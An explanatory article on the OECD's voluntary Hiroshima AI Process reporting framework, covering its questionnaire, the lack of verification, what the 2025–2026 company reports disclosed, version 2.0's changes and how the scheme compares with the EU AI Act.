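For Action 1, the OECD asks how organisations define or sort the risks of AI, and gives "unreasonable risks" as an example. For Action 4, one question is "Does your organization share and report incident-related information publicly?" For Action 6, another is "Does your organization have an insider threat detection program?" Organisations answer all three in their own words. Only one of the 39 questions has a yes/no field. It covers whether an organisation uses incident reports, including those from other organisations, to help identify risks.

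The OECD also changed the substance, adding a question about the sources of training data and dropping one about complying with the laws of different countries. It softened some of the wording. The draft included the question "What metrics are employed for quantitative risk evaluation?", while in version 1.0 the OECD asks only whether organisations use metrics and "with what caveats". It also replaced a question about how organisations conduct independent external tests with one about whether and how they use "external independent expertise", which a company could answer by describing an advisory board that has never tested a model.

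An organisation can take part only if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or to the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group, or that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI.

Almost any organisation in the eligible countries that works with AI could qualify. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, reports that the scheme is open to deployers as well as developers. Deployers put an AI system to use, whether or not they built it. The study also reports that the OECD defines advanced AI systems as machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions. The email sorter at Italy's social security administration would fit that definition, though the G7 wrote the Code for "the most advanced AI systems".

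### Checks and the brand

Participants must answer every question, attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge, and report again at least every 12 months. According to the OECD's rules for version 1.0, its staff check that each participant is based in an eligible country and has answered all the questions, and that its links and other supporting materials are accessible, but they "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". The OECD then publishes the full report under the participant's name.

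If a company wrote that outside experts test every model before release, the OECD's staff would confirm that the company had answered the question and that any link worked, but they wouldn't call the experts. They may ask for non-public supporting information, though the rules don't require them to. Checking the answers properly would require access to a company's records and systems, and the ministers' mandate gave the OECD no power to inspect anyone.

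Under the rules, the OECD may remove an organisation from its list of participants for knowingly giving false information or for acting in a way that doesn't match its report. But because the OECD doesn't check the answers, somebody else, such as a journalist or a former employee, would usually have to discover the mismatch.

The list is the "brand" that G7 leaders promised in Apulia and the ministers promised again in October 2024. It is a web page showing the participants' names, logos and reports. To appear on it, an organisation must commit to the Code and complete the questionnaire. The OECD states that a listing neither endorses the organisation's practices nor certifies that it complies with the Code. Lawyers at Covington repeated that warning less than two weeks after the launch, in Inside Global Tech's *OECD launches voluntary reporting framework on AI risk management practices*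 (2025).

The warning is accurate, because a company could answer that it has no insider threat programme and still pass all the OECD's checks. "Brand" is therefore an unfortunate word, since it sounds like a mark of quality, and a customer who sees a supplier's logo on an official page may well think the logo is one.

### What the pilot's participants got

The OECD only partly met the most popular request, for less repetition. The number of questions fell from 53 to 39, but many of the 39 are bundles. The one on information security alone has five numbered parts, and anyone who counts each question separately gets to more than 50. Two neighbouring questions both deal with sharing information about incidents. Bogen and colleagues found that about a third of the first 24 organisations to report referred readers back to their own earlier answers, which suggests that the form was still repetitive.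 (The OECD streamlined it again in version 2.0, launched in May 2026.)

The framework allows the flexible formatting that participants asked for. A sample report for an invented "ExampleCompany" (OECD, 2025) has long free-text answers, space for comments and an attached slide presentation. Organisations can also include links.

Twelve of them had asked for guidance that included word limits, but Bogen and colleagues note that version 1.0 has no page limit or set format. Companies later told the OECD that they weren't sure whether to describe the whole organisation or particular AI systems, or whether to write as developers or as deployers. Clearer instructions could have settled both questions before anyone began writing.

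The OECD mostly left the problem of definitions unresolved. Its definition of "advanced AI systems" is so broad that it hardly separates them from ordinary ones. The first question in version 1.0 leaves each organisation to explain what it means by "unreasonable risks", so the answers don't give readers a common standard for comparing companies.

The OECD says that it aligned the framework with several other risk management systems, as six participants had wanted, which may let companies reuse some of their material. But the OECD's disclaimer states that taking part "does not constitute compliance or equivalence with other frameworks", so companies must still meet any other requirements that apply to them.

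Some participants had asked what would happen to their answers, and some had suggested different levels of disclosure, with the option of publishing only aggregate results. The OECD chose to publish every organisation's answers in full and told organisations to leave out anything confidential. That was the right choice for a scheme meant to make companies comparable, since aggregate results would have hidden the differences between them. It also means that each company decides what is too sensitive to publish.

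## What have the companies' reports shown, and do they hold developers to account?

Companies have used the reporting framework to describe their policies, committees and testing programmes, but they have published very few results. Readers usually can't tell whether a developer manages risk the way it says it does, or whether a competitor does better, so the reports are a weak way of holding developers to account.

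### The first round

Sources give different totals for the first round because reports kept arriving. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists the first 19, which were published in April 2025 according to the *Reporting Framework* page of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. In September, Perset and Fialho Esposito's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025) analysed 20 reports for the OECD. Bogen and colleagues counted 24 by late November, after Amazon, Hitachi and three smaller organisations had joined the original 19. The final total is 25, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. That page also states that the September paper analysed all 25, but the paper covers only 20.

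All 13 companies that pledged in February 2025 to submit reports did so, although Amazon was late. Of the first 24 organisations to report, nine were Japanese and seven American, and none came from Britain, France or Italy. Because the OECD defined advanced AI broadly, some unexpected organisations took part, including Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea and three businesses with fewer than ten employees.

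According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, organisations evaluate risk by combining numerical measures with expert judgement. Many use red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and some of the testing tools are themselves AI. The larger technology firms use more advanced methods and pay more attention to risks to society as a whole.

Developers of highly capable models also set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), for instance, explains that the company tracks several categories of risk and scores its models in them. A model that scores "High" on capability must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the word "sufficiently" leaves the company a lot of discretion. This is still one of the more useful kinds of answer,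 because an outsider can at least ask which score a model received and what OpenAI did about it.

The answers on content provenance, meaning ways to show where a text or image came from, were less impressive. Most organisations tell users through their policies or product design that AI is involved, but far fewer mark the content itself. Larger firms were piloting watermarks, cryptographic signatures and content credentials (records of origin attached to a file), but the OECD (2025) found little use of them elsewhere. Marking the content matters because people who come across an image on another website won't see a notice in the app that made it.

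### How specific are the answers?

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) shows that a report can be complete and still contain little. The company answered all 39 questions in ten pages, but 33 of the answers do little more than refer the reader to other Anthropic pages, mostly sections of its Transparency Hub, a website about its models and commitments.

Anthropic answers the question of whether it has an insider threat detection programme by pointing to a section of the hub called "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards". This suggests that the answer is yes, but the report doesn't describe the programme. Anthropic does answer a few questions directly. All staff receive security and privacy training when they join and every year afterwards, and the company has signed an agreement with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information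 about threats and vulnerabilities.

Anthropic can change its website whenever it likes, so the report is a poor record of what the company claimed in April 2025, although the hub may well have contained everything the OECD wanted to know. About a third of the first 24 organisations relied heavily on links, and Bogen and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to compare companies or follow changes over time. They also noticed that the developers under the most public scrutiny, with plenty of staff to write a report, sometimes gave less detail than others.

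In the table that Bogen and colleagues compiled, the reports range from nine pages, for a tiny German consultancy, to 60, for Microsoft. OpenAI's has 30 and Google's 28. Length is a bad guide to substance. TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, filed the second-longest report, at 43 pages, but marked several sections "not applicable" because it doesn't deploy advanced AI systems.

### Can readers compare the companies?

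In January 2026, the Brookings Institution published the most thorough outside study of the first round, by Bogen and colleagues. They read the 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed the framework, worked for large AI companies or represented civil society. They found survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and researchers were the largest group, so the survey can't show how common any opinion is. It is still a decent source of complaints and suggestions. About half the respondents had heard of the framework but didn't know it in detail.

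(Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one of the study's contributors had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time it came out. The findings are hardly flattering to large AI companies, which is some reassurance.)

The reports are hard to compare, first because organisations wrote about different things. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. Eight wrote mainly as developers, six mainly as deployers, and the rest took a mixed or different approach. One company could therefore answer a question about testing by describing a general policy, while another answered it by describing a specific product.

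The larger problem is that companies described their red teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates, benchmark scores or other metrics that would show how well these worked. Most also did not distinguish what they were already doing from what they were planning or trying out. A sentence such as "we assess models before release" (an invented example) could describe an established practice or a planned one.

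The OECD's form is partly to blame, because many of its questions asked whether an organisation did something, and companies could answer truthfully without explaining how. On privacy, companies tended to write that they had policies but said little about how they obscured personal details in training data or stopped users from extracting them with prompts.

Bogen and colleagues also found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped to develop the framework had filed a report. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) lists the 17, including Meta, Mistral AI and Databricks, which were not among the first 24 reporters. Other members, such as the French testing laboratory LNE and the non-profit SaferAI, had much less reason to report, so the low share exaggerates developers' reluctance. Meta's absence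 is harder to excuse, since it builds advanced models and helped to develop the questions.

### The dispute over rankings and checks

Ema and colleagues give the best account of the participants' own case. In April and May 2025 they interviewed representatives of 11 of the first 19 organisations, seven Japanese companies and four American ones (Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce). They spent 30 to 45 minutes with each company and promised the interviewees anonymity. Most interviewees had drafted their company's answers. The researchers also approached the other eight organisations, including Anthropic, but could not arrange interviews, in some cases because nobody replied.

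Many interviewees valued preparing the report as much as the report itself, because the work forced departments that rarely talked to each other to agree on who was responsible for what. Several Japanese companies found this coordination difficult, which suggests they needed it. The OECD's analysis also mentions better communication between technical, legal and executive teams. These benefits are plausible, but the evidence comes from people who had just spent weeks or months on the exercise and had some reason to think it worthwhile.

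Some companies wrote their reports for regulators or international bodies, some for business customers, and others for the general public. A report for engineers at a client company would include different details from one for shareholders.

In June 2025, at a meeting in Tokyo, the researchers showed participants a sample ranking of the reports, and some objected strongly. They feared that rankings would discourage companies from taking part and, according to the OECD, punish honesty. A simple scoring system could easily rank a company that writes two vague paragraphs about its "security culture" above one that admits it has no insider threat programme. Ema and colleagues largely agree. They want the reports treated as a "credit for transparency efforts" and suggest leaving external audits to a mechanism outside the framework.

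This is a good argument against a crude league table, but a much weaker one against checking the companies' answers. An auditor can confirm that a company tests its models before release without ranking it against others. Checks would also help candid companies by making it harder for their competitors to exaggerate. Under a modest proposal from Bogen and colleagues, companies would state which parts of a report had been independently audited, who audited them, when, and what the auditors found.

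Bogen and colleagues raise the possibility that companies also dislike comparison because it might expose gaps in their practices, although they don't show that this motivated the objectors in Tokyo. Salesforce, one of the companies that Ema and colleagues interviewed, takes a more commercial view in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*. For transparency to be a competitive advantage, customers have to be able to compare the companies.

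In its June 2025 statement to G7 leaders, the advocacy group CAIDP called the first reports "a meaningful step toward greater public accountability" but argued that voluntary commitments can't provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights. It asked for enforceable laws based on the Hiroshima principles.

The critics have the stronger argument about accountability. Publication puts some pressure on companies, because a false statement in a public report can embarrass them. But holding a developer to account requires showing that it failed to meet some standard. Readers of the first-round reports could rarely do that, because the reports followed no common standard and contained few metrics, and nobody checked them.

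### Version 2.0

At their December 2025 meeting in Montréal, G7 ministers asked for more readable reports. The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026 at an event that Tech7 organised alongside the G7 digital and technology ministers' meeting in Paris. According to the OECD (2026), organisations from seven countries had tested it first.

The new form distinguishes between model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. This addresses the first round's confusion over roles and should help small companies, which often can't answer questions about how someone else trained the model they use. Organisations can also refer to tools in the OECD's existing catalogue, which may reduce how much they have to explain.

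The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* explains that several questions now combine tick-boxes with free text. Readers can count how many organisations claim a practice and see how each describes it, which is an improvement on searching through 60 pages of prose. The OECD also added questions about AI agents, systems that can carry out a series of steps and use other software with limited human direction.

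The improvements make companies' claims easier to compare but don't give readers more reason to trust them. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* keeps the rule that staff won't verify the substance of reports. None of the changes the OECD announced at the launch requires companies to publish test results or state whether an outsider has audited their answers. Tick-boxes might even make the lack of checks a bigger problem, because ticking a box takes almost no effort and doesn't show whether the programme behind it employs two people or two hundred.

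The OECD's emphasis has also shifted. In March 2024 the ministers wanted monitoring to "foster accountability". At the launch of version 2.0, Yasushi Masaki, the OECD's deputy secretary-general, said that sharing practices would help more industries and firms to adopt AI, as IT-Online reported. Accountability and wider adoption are compatible up to a point, but the scheme is meant to attract small companies, which gives the OECD good reason to keep its demands light.

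### The second round

Organisations submitted 31 reports between June and September 2026. By the launch, more than 50 had pledged to submit one, so at least 20 pledges were still outstanding at the end of September. The OECD has moved the cut-off for its next analysis from 1 September 2026 to 15 January 2027.

The first detailed findings concern agents. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* reports that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy them, for purposes ranging from internal research to customer service and healthcare. Twenty of the 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 16 describe how they deal with agents in managing risk over a system's lifetime. Perhaps more interesting, six organisations build or deploy agents but report no specific way of identifying the risks.

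Only eight of the 26 organisations describe assessing an agent's tools, data, memory and connections to other systems as well as the model. These matter because an agent's risks depend heavily on what it can reach. A model that drafts emails is fairly harmless if a person sends them, but much less so if it can search the company's files and send messages on its own. One of the eight is a business with fewer than ten employees, which checks what each AI tool "could do without human action", so lack of money is evidently not the only reason that others don't do this.

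These figures are more informative than anything in the first round's analysis because they give a count and a denominator. They still measure only what organisations report. An organisation might assess its agents thoroughly but describe the assessment badly, or make a poor assessment sound thorough.

The pledge list that the OECD published in May 2026 included these developers of leading models: OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and the French company Mistral AI. Anthropic and Google were not on it, although both had reported in 2025. Of the 13 companies that made the original pledge in February 2025, ten pledged again. The three missing from the list were Anthropic, Google and NTT.

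An organisation can file a report without pledging, so the list alone doesn't prove that Anthropic or Google has left the scheme. The OECD's rules call for a new report at least every 12 months, so both companies' next reports were due in April 2026. But in its May announcement the OECD only "invited" organisations to update their reports annually, which puts little pressure on a company that would prefer not to return.

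### How does the EU's law differ?

European Union law requires developers to do several of the things that the OECD asks them to describe. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. The most demanding of these rules apply to the most capable models, which the law classes as having "systemic risk".

| Subject | What the OECD asks organisations to describe | What the EU AI Act requires |
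|---|---|---|
| Testing | How they test models and evaluate risks | Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and reduce the risks |
| Incidents | Whether and how they share information | The same providers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office |
| Security | How they protect models and other assets | The same providers must ensure adequate cybersecurity |
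| Training data | Whether they provide information about its sources | Providers of all general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they used |
| AI-generated content | Whether they use labels or watermarks | Providers must make synthetic content detectable by machine, with some exceptions |

The European Commission has much stronger means of enforcement than the OECD, which can at most remove an organisation from its list. The Commission can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

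The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* presents the reporting framework and the Act as complementary, with some justification. Much of the documentation under the Act goes to regulators or to companies that build on a model, whereas anyone can read the reports on the OECD's website. The reporting framework also covers organisations that do no business in Europe. For those that do, the voluntary reports may partly describe preparations for the law. Hersey's *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (2025) notes how often companies in the first round named EU legislation as an influence on their approach to governance.
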